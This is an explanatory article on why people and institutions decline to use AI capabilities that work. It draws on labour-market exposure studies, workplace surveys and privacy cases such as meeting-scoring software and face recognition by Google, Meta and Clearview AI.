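# AI capabilities that work but that users and institutions decline to deploy

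## What counts as a usable AI capability that people decline

An AI capability is something an AI system can do under test conditions. Many capabilities never reach ordinary work, usually because the system makes too many mistakes outside the laboratory, costs too much, or hasn't been installed yet. Sometimes the system works and the price is reasonable, but the people who could use it decide not to. For example, a company might leave its software's staff-grading feature switched off, or a lawyer who has a drafting tool might write a letter herself.

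A refusal is a decision not to use a feasible capability that is available to the decider and would bring them a practical gain. The decider is the person or institution that can say yes or no. A capability is feasible if it can do the job at acceptable reliability and cost in the setting where people would use it, which is harder than passing a test. Forecasts of what AI will do to jobs, or of what harm it could cause, depend on assumptions about refusals, because they go wrong if they count every working capability as one in use.

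*Individual Resistance to IT Innovations*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, says researchers have paid far more attention to adopters than to everyone else. It divides the others into five groups: people who weighed the information and decided against the technology, people who postponed the decision, people with no interest, people who had never heard of it, and discontinuers, who used it and then stopped. Refusals come from the first group and from discontinuers who stopped although the technology worked. The best-known theory of how inventions spread, from Everett Rogers's 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, uses a broader category. EBSCO's summary of the theory defines rejection as a decision "not to adopt an innovation", which is too broad here because it includes someone waiting for a cheaper model.

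### From a capability to its effects

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor adapted the older theory to AI and separated three stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Innovation is making products from those methods. Diffusion is the broader social process by which use of the products spreads. It consists of many separate decisions by individuals, teams and firms, and Narayanan and Kapoor call each decision adoption. Reviewing their work for Jotwell in June 2026, the legal scholar Paul Ohm gives an example in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and convincing law firms to take up the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

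Someone can decline at each of these points. A laboratory can decline to pursue a method, or can train a model and not release it. A software company can build a product around the model and leave one function out. Once the research tool is on sale, a law firm can decline to buy it, or a partner in a firm that bought it can decline to use it. A client can insist on a human, and a court can forbid filings that relied on the tool.

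In a September 2025 follow-up guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor judge a capability's diffusion by how many people use it, for how long and for what. Releasing it in a product that millions of people can open is not enough. They also separate the learning that individuals do from the changes in organisations and law that many parties have to make together. This gives four steps, and Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, match each to a different measure. Benchmarks (standardised tests) assess methods, uplift studies assess products by comparing how well professionals do with and without the tool, surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the changes in organisations and law. A benchmark score therefore covers only the first of the four steps and is not enough to show that a profession is about to change.

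The guide has one more point that bears directly on refusals. In the 1990s high prices and slow telephone lines kept most people off the internet for years, so they had no decision to make. New AI capabilities reach hundreds of millions of users almost at once, and "not using AI is somewhat of an active choice". (Narayanan and Kapoor also draw reassuring conclusions about AI risk, which a reader can leave aside and still use the stages.)

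Five types of people and institutions decide whether to use an AI capability: developers, buyers, professionals, end users and public authorities. One often accepts a tool that another declines. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 interviews with people in or close to medicine, law, journalism and the public sector in the United States. It distinguishes three things that surveys of "AI adoption" tend to combine: whether an organisation procures a tool, whether a professional there chooses to consult it regularly, and how often a professional who consults it replaces her own judgement with its output, which the paper calls reliance. A hospital that has bought a diagnostic system may therefore count as an adopter even if most of its doctors don't use it.

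### A four-part test

An absence is a refusal when four things hold:

1. The system works in the real setting, with an error rate that the setting can tolerate. The natural comparison is the error rate of whoever does the job now.
2. The system is open to the decider, who can lawfully get it and use it.
3. It offers the decider a practical gain over the present method, after the cost of running it and switching to it.
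4. The decider, having had time to take it up, still does not use it.

Unreliable systems fail the first part. Costly ones fail the third, and there may be a great many of them. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) cites earlier work on computer vision which found that most potential uses are unattractive if firms must build the models themselves. Uses forbidden by law fail the second part for the firm, which is obeying the law, although the legislature that passed it may still be refusing the capability. Hidden use fails the fourth part because people are using the capability without admitting it. Observers can easily mistake this for refusal, and the experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people underestimate how much others use AI.

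The hardest case to classify is lag, which is delay from learning, integration or investment without any objection to the use itself. On any given day, a lagging firm looks just like a refusing one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), health care AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) reports that firms that have already bought generative AI are still learning where it belongs in their workflow.

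A firm can also study a useful system and decide against it for now without objecting to its use, and such a delay is not a refusal. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install a system now, run a pilot, or wait. Installing now earns money at once but ties the firm to an architecture that will capture only part of the improvement still to come. If installing early teaches the firm nothing, faster expected progress favours waiting whenever the probability that later adoption will be profitable exceeds the share of future improvement that today's installation would capture. With a probability of 80% and a share of 30%, news that next year's models will be better makes buying this year relatively less attractive. The model is theoretical, and Tewari, who works at an investment firm, does not count the firms in this position.

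### A simple adoption rule

The reasons for and against can go into one sum. A decider adopts when

B − C − eL − R − S > 0

Here B is the benefit over the present method, and C is the cost of running the system and switching to it. The error rate e is the share of uses in which the system gets it wrong, and L is the loss the decider bears per error, so eL is the expected loss per use. R is the burden of privacy objections, which includes complaints, consent procedures and lost customers. S is the burden of social penalties and dislike, from a colleague's disapproval to a strike, and it includes the decider's own distaste. As an example of S, one of Yu and colleagues' interviewees said that it had become "a little shameful to even just use ChatGPT" for legal work.

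All the terms are in the same unit, say dollars per use. Errors that the old method made and the new one avoids belong in B, or the sum would count them twice. The third part of the test, practical gain, is met when B exceeds C.

The test above counts gains and losses to whoever decides whether to use the AI, even when the public would benefit from a different decision. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) models doctors who earn a margin on every scan they review. AI that prepares the images saves them time on work they still bill for, but AI that reads the scan alone removes that billing. In the simplest version of the example, assistance is worth 0.25 per case to the doctors and the margin on a review is 0.50. They gain 0.25 per case while the AI only assists, but lose 0.25 overall once it replaces the review, so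 AI that is better for patients can leave doctors worse off. Under the test, doctors who reject the AI that replaces their reviews are not refusing a usable capability, because they would not gain from it. An insurer that would gain but holds back because the doctors object is refusing one, and the doctors' opposition counts as part of S in the insurer's calculation.

A better model raises B and lowers C and e. An objection is performance-based if it fades under those changes, and principle-based if it remains however well the system performs. Principle-based objections are reflected in R and S, which a better model need not change. It may even raise them, because an accurate judgement is more intrusive than one everyone can dismiss.

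The rule is crude in two ways. It covers only a single moment, so even when the sum is positive, a firm in Tewari's position may do better by waiting. It also assumes that a large enough benefit can outweigh any objection. A manager who thinks it wrong to let a machine grade colleagues is not making that trade-off, and the rule can represent her only by setting S higher than any benefit on offer.

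### The meeting assistant

An invented company uses meeting software that writes the minutes and could also score every speaker's contribution, which would save managers time at appraisals. In a trial on the company's own meetings, the scores agreed with experienced managers about as often as the managers agreed with each other. The company leaves scoring off because staff do not want a grade for every meeting. The figures per meeting are B = $20, C = $4, e = 5%, L = $60, R = $6 and S = $9, so the expected loss from errors is $3. Each row of the table changes only one fact.

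| Fact changed | The sum, in dollars | What the absence is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 − 4 − 3 − 6 − 9 = −2 | Refusal by the company |
| 30% of scores are wrong | 20 − 4 − 18 − 6 − 9 = −17 | Unreliability |
| Each wrong score costs the company $360 in compensation | 20 − 4 − 18 − 6 − 9 = −17 | Refusal, over liability |
| Running the function costs $25 | 20 − 25 − 3 − 6 − 9 = −23 | High cost |
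| Staff have no objection | 20 − 4 − 3 = 13 | Lag, if the function is still off |
| A statute bans such scoring | Irrelevant | Prohibition; any refusal is the legislature's |
| The vendor removes the function | Irrelevant | Refusal by the developer |
| Managers paste the minutes into a private chatbot and ask it for scores | Irrelevant | Hidden use |

The second and third rows have the same total. In one the software is bad, and in the other it is exactly as good as before but its mistakes have become expensive for the company. One has to look at e and L separately to distinguish the two cases.

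In an article first published in May 2024, Microsoft (2024) described how its assistant Copilot might, if prompted, rank employees' performance during a meeting. Microsoft's German works council, which represents employees, objected. In December 2024 Office 365 for IT Pros' *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (2024) described a new setting that let customers stop Copilot from inferring emotions or evaluating people in meetings. Microsoft extended the block to all users in March 2026, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026) reported, so nobody can now ask Copilot who made the most positive contribution. Because Microsoft now makes this decision instead of its customers, a company that goes without Copilot's rankings today is not refusing them.

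Read AI sells a related tool that displays talk time and an engagement score during calls. According to TechRadar's *New Zoom tool will warn you if you’re boring everyone*, its makers also wanted to prevent anyone from using it to assess individual contributions, so they sent engagement data to the dashboard only in aggregate and let any participant switch the tool off for everyone.

It is unclear whether Microsoft's decision passes the first part of the test. Microsoft's account includes no measure of the rankings' accuracy, and the German council's complaint combined two objections. The council objected on principle to evaluating individual performance, and it also objected to making inferences about employees without the data to support them, a problem that better data could fix.

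### Why the label is hard to apply

That mixture is common, so we can't tell the type of objection from the words people use. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the "ethical" reasons that scientists who program gave for avoiding AI tools. Environmental impact came up 25 times and the conduct of AI companies 24 times. But 13 answers expressed general mistrust, one of them because machine learning "has serious limitations", and 5 concerned the spread of bad code. Those 18 answers are largely doubts about quality, and some would presumably go away if the tools improved.

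Institutions can also present an objection to a system as a practical problem. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) describes the case of Alpaca, a Stanford language model that critics attacked over misinformation. When the university withdrew it, the spokesperson's public statement mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Motives are harder to determine in radiology. Its professional bodies told the US drug regulator in 2020 that autonomous reading of scans might perform unevenly from site to site, which may well have been true. Loss of fees would also explain their opposition, and Fooken and colleagues decline to attribute motives.

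The reasons found for abandoning AI systems also depend heavily on where one looks for cases. Chappidi and Singh examined 91 abandoned AI systems from a public incident database and found ethical concerns in 81 of them. They then asked practitioners about systems that had been abandoned or that the practitioners thought should have been. Ethical concerns figured in 3 of those 17 cases, and development problems, such as poor data or weak performance, figured in 14. The survey is tiny, and an incident database naturally overrepresents controversial systems. Still, anyone who collected refusals from the news would greatly overestimate how often people refuse on principle.

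People can also be wrong about B. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* used AI unless they thought they could finish the task faster alone. The study also found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. So a person who skips the tool for a simple task may be right that there was nothing to gain, even if an observer thinks it would have helped.

A high test score doesn't prove that a system works in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors large numbers of false alarms. It had been developed using data on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was in effect relying on doctors' own response to the infection. Judged by the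 published score, a hospital that rejected the tool on principle would have seemed to be declining a usable capability, when the tool didn't work well enough to count as one. Likewise, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, which tests knowledge of the law much more than the work lawyers do every day.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only sure way to learn whether an application is useful is to build it and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. This makes refusals hard to assess, because a user or institution that declines early enough also prevents the trial. The strongest cases are therefore those in which the user or institution ran a pilot before declining, or in which a comparable one elsewhere adopted the system and it worked.

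## How far use of AI falls short of what it can do

In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026). The paper estimates that AI could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical jobs, and that people were already giving 33% of all the work in those jobs to Claude. Some of the 61-point gap may be work that AI would be doing if people let it. But the gap also includes work that people do with other companies' chatbots, tasks that AI gets wrong or that aren't worth automating, and even some work that Claude already helps with.

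### How the two figures are calculated

Massenkoff and McCrory started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in around 800 occupations. They took their feasibility ratings from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do that (for example, to look up records or process images), and 0 otherwise. A job's theoretical exposure is the average rating of its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

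Observed exposure is based on data on Claude use from August and November 2025, which Anthropic had matched to the same task list. A feasible task counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use. It gets full weight if people hand the whole task to Claude and half weight if Claude only assists, because the measure is meant to track which jobs AI might displace. A job's score is again an average across its tasks, weighted by time. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero.

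An invented records clerk in a town hall shows how the sums work.

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Claude use | Adds to theoretical exposure | Adds to observed exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering routine emails | 25% | 1 | Automated | 25 | 25 |
| Drafting reports | 30% | 1 | Assistive | 30 | 15 |
| Checking forms for errors | 20% | 1 | None | 20 | 0 |
| Finding files in the town's database | 15% | 0.5 | None | 7.5 | 0 |
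| Helping visitors at the counter | 10% | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 82.5% | 40% |

The gap is 42.5 points, but 15 of those come from drafting reports, which clerks already do with Claude's help. The other 27.5 come from work they do without it. If clerks used Claude for everything it could help with, but only as an assistant, the formula would still give a gap of half.

The same arithmetic applies to the published figures. An observed exposure of 33% could mean that people fully automate a third of the work in computer jobs, or that they use Claude as an assistant for two thirds of it. So Claude plays no part in the work that makes up between 28 and 61 points of the 61-point gap. Massenkoff and McCrory found that other reasonable choices, including a different weight for assistive use, barely change which jobs rank highest, but the size of the gap still depends on the weight.

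Observed exposure can also overstate uptake, because a task counts as covered once it passes the threshold, whether nearly all clerks use Claude for it or only one in ten. A job can therefore score high even if most people in it never use Claude.

### What the gap cannot show

The ratings describe the language models of early 2023. Raters had to imagine a model that could read at most 2,000 words and knew nothing about recent events. Current models can do much more, so many jobs would probably get a higher theoretical score today, though computer jobs, already at 94%, can't rise much. People have also found new uses for Claude since November 2025. Both figures have moved, so the March study doesn't show whether the gap has widened or narrowed.

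The ratings also leave out rules and costs, so a task can score 1 even if using AI for it would break a rule or cost more than it saves. Massenkoff and McCrory mention authorising drug refills, which scores 1 but never appeared in the Claude data. In that task, somebody has to answer for a wrong prescription. Other tasks are too small for AI to be worth using. If our clerk spends two minutes a day on a log entry, a tool that halves the time saves her one minute, which she could easily lose opening the tool and checking its work. Theoretical exposure is a rough guide to capability and doesn't reliably show whether a use is feasible or brings a practical gain.

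The data also cover only one company's products, so a clerk who does all her drafting in ChatGPT adds nothing to observed exposure. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with their own representative survey of US workers. The correlation between any two of the four sources on which tasks people use AI for was below 0.4. They attribute much of this disagreement to the way companies sort chats into tasks. The sorting software has access to the conversation but usually not to the user's occupation, so a lawyer polishing a brief looks like an editor. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, a task that O*NET assigns to occupations with only 2.4% of workers. Bick and colleagues name Massenkoff and McCrory's study among those whose occupational measures are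 likely to be inaccurate for this reason.

Their own method was to show each worker the ten most important tasks in her occupation, ask which ones she regularly does, and then ask which of those she had used AI for. The answers show that AI use is widespread but limited. According to Equitable Growth's column of the same name (2026), at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half of workers use it. Firms show a similar pattern. TechInformed reports that in the US Census Bureau's 2026 survey, 57% of the firms that used AI in any business function used it in no more than three.

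The exposure ratings are a mediocre guide to how much workers in these surveys use AI. The ratings that Bick and colleagues tried predicted between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their ratings suggest, and people with a lot of freedom in how they work use it more. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shortfall in office jobs, from a separate survey of 25,146 US workers. Both teams suggest that workplace rules could partly explain these gaps. Bick and colleagues also suggest privacy barriers and modest technical skills, while Hartley and colleagues suggest social norms and personal preference. Neither team tested these explanations against each other.

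### What Claude's users think it could do

Anthropic's Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, combined answers from about 9,700 Claude users with records of how they used Claude in May and June. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own, choosing from five bands ranging from "almost none" to "nearly all". Across occupations, their estimates were higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure.

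The users' estimates fell below theoretical exposure, as expected, since doing a task alone is harder than halving the time it takes. But they exceeded observed exposure. If the users are right, AI could do a fair amount of work that even people who like Claude still do themselves. Anthropic offers two other explanations, which are that not everybody does every task listed for their occupation and that the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more. The sample was clearly unrepresentative, since about 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. The users were also judging AI in general, while observed exposure counts only Claude.

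People with at least 15 years in their line of work put the share about 10 points lower than people in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgement and knowledge of context, and experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. They may see difficulties that beginners miss, or they may have more to lose if AI can do their work, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

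### Unreliability, cost and lag

People may work without AI for any of four reasons: the system is too unreliable, it costs too much, they haven't got round to using it, or they refuse to. Of these, researchers have measured cost most carefully, though for a different kind of AI.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, identified 420 tasks that computer vision (software that interprets images) might do, from inspecting products to reading medical scans. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running such a system for five years, and compared that cost with the wages it would replace. In one example, a bakery has five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Using a camera instead would save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than the system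 would cost. A chain with hundreds of bakeries could spread that cost. Svanberg and colleagues use the term "minimum viable scale" for the point at which the system becomes as cheap as the labor it replaces.

At 2024 costs, the vision tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages that US businesses paid for vision tasks. An exposure study, which estimates which tasks AI could do, would count the other 77% as a gap between capability and use, even if nobody had objected to using AI.

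The same research group has since revised the model to let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating for a single firm. The two models count different things, so the drop from 23% isn't evidence of a change in the economy. Li and colleagues find that partial automation is often cheapest, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first, and that the proportion worth automating rises steeply when many firms share one system.

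That last result limits how far the vision figures apply to chatbots. A language model is already a shared system, so the town hall in the example can subscribe to one without building anything. Cost should therefore explain less of the gap in office work than in bakeries, although I know of no sound estimate of how much less.

Upkeep costs money too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. One interviewee, the operations director of a large law firm, planned to have AI write the firm a recruitment dashboard but dropped the idea after working out the cost, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

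Lag is harder to quantify, but there is some evidence of it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people how much time AI saves on the tasks it suits best. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said such a task now takes a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Some of that difference presumably comes from practice, which other workers could acquire, and some must come from the kind of work Anthropic's staff do.

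For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 specialists, 11 at environmental organisations and the rest in humanitarian and development work, to separate organisations that lacked the capacity to use AI from those that had rejected a particular use. Individual staff had often taken up AI while their organisations were held back by scattered data, missing expertise and inertia. But interviewees also described limits that a bigger budget would not remove, saying that sustainability, neutrality and the trust of local communities could rule out a use however efficient it was.

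The evidence on unreliability is mostly personal testimony. A lawyer named Bloch told Fortune (2026) that the AI tools she tried for legal research invented information, even those made for lawyers. AI doesn't work for her purposes, so she isn't refusing a usable capability.

### Why professionals decline

Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 professionals about such choices: six from medicine, four each from journalism and the public sector, and two from law. The most useful part of the study compares how different professions treat much the same tool.

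Interviewees from journalism, law and the public sector said that software for searching and sorting large collections of documents was useful and in use. Doctors could use it to go through patients' histories, which might save them a great deal of work, but the medical interviewees said that they and their colleagues seldom do. They trusted their own judgement, had established tools such as risk scores, doubted that AI added much, and worried about malpractice claims. Journalists, by contrast, often work on subjects they don't know well, and may face no more than a mild reprimand for an error at the research stage.

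Doctors liked software that adapts a text to its readers because it could turn medical language into something patients could follow. Public health staff had a use for it because they were short of time. Law was the exception, as no one described lawyers using it. Lawyers' work depends on their own wording, and clients may be paying partly for direct contact with their lawyer.

The doctors aren't necessarily refusing AI that works, since they doubt how much value it adds, which is a concern about performance. Their fear of malpractice claims, however, is unrelated to performance. The clearest refusal in the interviews came from someone in the public sector who sometimes used AI for ideas but said, "I do believe in authoring everything I write myself."

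Other objections were already weakening. One interviewee had asked a model to explain vaccines to Black readers, and it compared vaccines to a bulletproof vest. When the interviewee tried again more recently, the model no longer did this. Another interviewee had seen clinicians become more receptive to AI after their hospital introduced a secure chatbot. The study is better evidence of what reasons exist than of how common they are, since the sample included only two lawyers and some interviewees were recruited because they had published on AI.

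### What non-users say

Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports the reasons people gave for not using AI tools that their employers provide, so lack of access doesn't explain their choice.

| Reason | Never use AI | Use it infrequently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Privacy, security or compliance concerns | 43% | 38% |
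| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

About a quarter of non-users in the same survey had tried AI and found it unhelpful, and roughly a fifth felt they lacked the skills, according to the news agency UNB.

The first three rows can't be added up to show that most non-use is refusal, because many people gave more than one reason. Someone who opposes AI on ethical grounds may also think it useless for her job. If the 39% who see no use for AI are right, they have nothing to gain from it, so by the earlier test they aren't refusing anything, and at most 61% of non-users could be. If the 46% who prefer their present way of working include all of that 39% and everyone with privacy or ethical objections, only 7% of non-users object to AI without also thinking it useless to them. Gallup could narrow this range by publishing how the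 answers overlap.

Even the people left in that range may not all be refusing to use AI. "Compliance" may mean that the employer, rather than the employee, has ruled it out. Some people who prefer their present habits may change them once a colleague demonstrates something better. Kemp found that 88% of employees who strongly agreed that AI fitted their existing systems used it at least a few times a week, compared with 55% of the rest. This suggests that much of the reluctance comes from awkward software, although frequent users may judge the fit more generously.

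Surveys of non-users also miss people who use AI for some tasks and decline it for others, because a survey like Gallup's would count them as users. UNB describes a contract administrator in Maryland who gives AI simple jobs but makes her own presentations because she is already confident making them.

Firms' reasons are less well documented, but some of the companies in Anthropic's interviews come close to meeting the full test for refusal. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026) that they built automation that worked and then shelved it. The reasons included staff resistance, an uneven division of the work and a lack of supporting arrangements. One law firm went back to its old process after employees objected. All 58 companies were already Claude customers, so the interviews don't cover firms that rejected AI from the start.

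### Use that employees hide

Some employees who seem to refuse AI are using it and hiding the benefit. An executive in the same interviews discovered that employees didn't want to tell him how much time AI was saving them, because they hoped to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. They had a reason to keep quiet, since the benefits of AI go mostly to the company. 虎嗅网 reports that among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% benefited employees directly and 1% gave them more rest.

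A manager who sees no change in output may conclude that her staff have rejected the tool when they are using it secretly, and a survey that relies on managers will contain the same mistake. Usage records are more reliable because they include secret users, though Claude's data cover only those who use Claude. One executive's story can't show how common secret use is, but it does mean that counts of refusal based on what employees admit to at work are likely to be too high.

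### How much of the gap is refusal

For computer and mathematical jobs, up to 33 points of the 61-point gap may be assistive use that the formula counts at half weight. The other 28 or more include use of rival chatbots as well as unreliability, cost, lag and refusal, and none of the studies separates these causes. Gallup's range of 7% to 61% can't be used to work out refusal's share, because it counts people who never use AI, while the gap is measured in hours of work. The present data therefore don't support any percentage for refusal. They show only that refusal occurs, as with the shelved automation at the law firm, and that it accounts for less than the whole gap.

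Office and administrative work is the most promising place to look for more cases where AI works but people decline to use it. Its theoretical exposure to AI is 90%, the tools are cheap, and two independent surveys find that office workers use AI less than exposure ratings predict. If privacy and compliance rules are the reason, employers are the ones declining, and many clerks may be willing to use it.

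## Privacy and the refusal to identify or watch people

Most employees who told Gallup that privacy concerns kept them from using AI were presumably thinking of their own data or their employer's. Much of the harm from software that identifies strangers or watches people falls instead on bystanders, who never chose the product and may not know someone nearby is using it.

A customer who dislikes a product can refuse to buy it, which costs the seller money, but a bystander has no purchase to withhold. Suppose a pair of glasses names everyone its wearer looks at, and is worth $2 a day to her after her costs. She passes 1,000 people a day, each of whom would pay one cent to stay anonymous. She gains $2 and they lose $10 in total, but she still wears the glasses, because the adoption rule includes only the decider's gains and losses. The passers-by change the result only if someone makes the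 wearer or the manufacturer pay for their loss, through a lawsuit, a fine or a campaign that drives customers away. That payment is part of R, the burden of privacy objections.

Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem. In March 2026, three US senators wrote to Meta about its reported plans for face-recognition glasses. They pointed out that a wearer could scan thousands of faces in a day and that bystanders would have no practical way to consent, or even to know they were being scanned (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Even with an opt-out list, the glasses would have to scan a passer-by's face to check whether she was on it.

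### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that people give out information in particular settings, each with norms about who may pass on what, and that a practice violates privacy when it moves information against those norms. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness, but not to tell her employer. Nissenbaum's argument offers an answer to a common defense of face recognition, that a face in the street or a photo on the open web is public.

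Nissenbaum's theory describes any flow of information by five facts, which show what changes when glasses can name strangers.

| | A glance in the street | Glasses that name strangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the information is about | A passer-by | The same passer-by |
| Who supplies it | She does, by being there | She does, along with whoever posted photos of her |
| Who receives it | People nearby | The wearer, and perhaps the manufacturer |
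| What it is | A face | A face, a name and perhaps a workplace |
| On what terms | People look briefly and forget | The wearer can search it and perhaps keep it |

Everything that face-recognition glasses reveal about a person may already be public somewhere. For example, an employer might put a woman's photo on its website so that clients can find her. A man on the train could learn where she works by using the glasses to match her face to that photo.

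On this theory, breaking a norm counts against a practice, but its defenders can still justify it by showing that the new flow serves people better than the old one. A blind person who wants to know which of her friends has just come in has a good case. But norms shift with habit, so if enough people wore the glasses, strangers might come to expect to be named. In their letter, the senators raised the same worry about "normalizing mass surveillance". Nissenbaum's second step helps, because a practice can be normal and still serve people badly, but it also means that norms alone can't settle the argument.

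### What Google and Facebook held back

By 2011, Google had face recognition software that could name strangers. Its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a conference that May, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it" (quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*). Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book on face recognition, said in *'Too dangerous'* (Allyn, 2023) that Schmidt feared what a dictator might do with it.

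It's less clear how well the software worked. The Star Tribune reported that Schmidt told a university audience it had a 50% chance of identifying a person from a front-on shot if the internet held at least 13 pictures of them. That rate is far too low for border control, but it might be enough for someone who wants to know a stranger's name, provided the software mostly failed by returning no name rather than a wrong one. Schmidt's figure doesn't separate the two kinds of failure.

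Facebook ran face recognition for years, mainly to suggest whom to tag in photos. Its parent company, Meta, shut the system down in November 2021, although more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. The closure meant deleting over a billion face templates, the stored measurements that software compares with a new photo. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021), then Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, cited growing public concern and the absence of clear rules from regulators. He also acknowledged that automatic image descriptions for blind users would no longer include people's names.

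Facebook also had legal reasons. It had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that requires consent for face scans. It had also promised the Federal Trade Commission, as part of a $5 billion settlement, to get users' express consent before scanning their faces, according to Gizmodo's *Concerns Over Meta's Smart Glasses Have Reached the U.S. Senate* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says that Meta stopped only because of such legal and financial consequences. But the Illinois lawsuit was itself a privacy objection, and companies take harm to bystanders into account when they have to pay for it. Oddly, Facebook gave up a system that recognised only people who had opted in, and so did relatively little harm to bystanders.

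Hill said in Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023) that technology companies had all agreed not to build an app that names a stranger from a photo. Such an agreement lasts only while everyone able to build the app shares it. Schmidt expected it to fail, saying in 2011 that "some company, by the way, is going to cross that line," according to Newser's *Google* (2011).

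### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Two small companies released tools that can identify strangers by their faces. One is PimEyes, which two programmers founded in Poland in 2017 and which lets anybody search the web for a face. It had about a dozen staff when Allyn wrote about it, and the basic version was free. Its rules allow people to search only for themselves or for someone who consents, but nothing stops them from searching for anyone else. PimEyes returns web pages instead of names, but a user can usually work out the name from those pages.

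Clearview AI collected billions of photos from the internet without asking the people in them, and it sells searches of the collection to police. In September 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Clearview a $9.2 million contract. According to Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*, the agency skipped competitive bidding under a rule for cases in which only one vendor can meet the need. If ICE was right, the big companies' decision not to sell such a service had left Clearview without competitors.

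The benefits to police may be large. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) reports that an operation with a child protection group located 34 missing children and teenagers, though this is the seller's own account.

Privacy law has restricted Clearview without stopping it. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private businesses in the United States. The same year, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. One tribunal overturned the penalty because it thought Clearview's work for foreign police lay outside UK law. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*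 (2025). RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) says the higher tribunal left open whether the fine should stand. The law firm Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reports that Clearview then won permission to appeal.

Clearview was still fighting the UK's ICO in October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. A company in court has reason to exaggerate, but if Clearview is right, a regulator could stop it, which Google's restraint could not do. Meanwhile, Clearview is expanding its product. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's background and associates.

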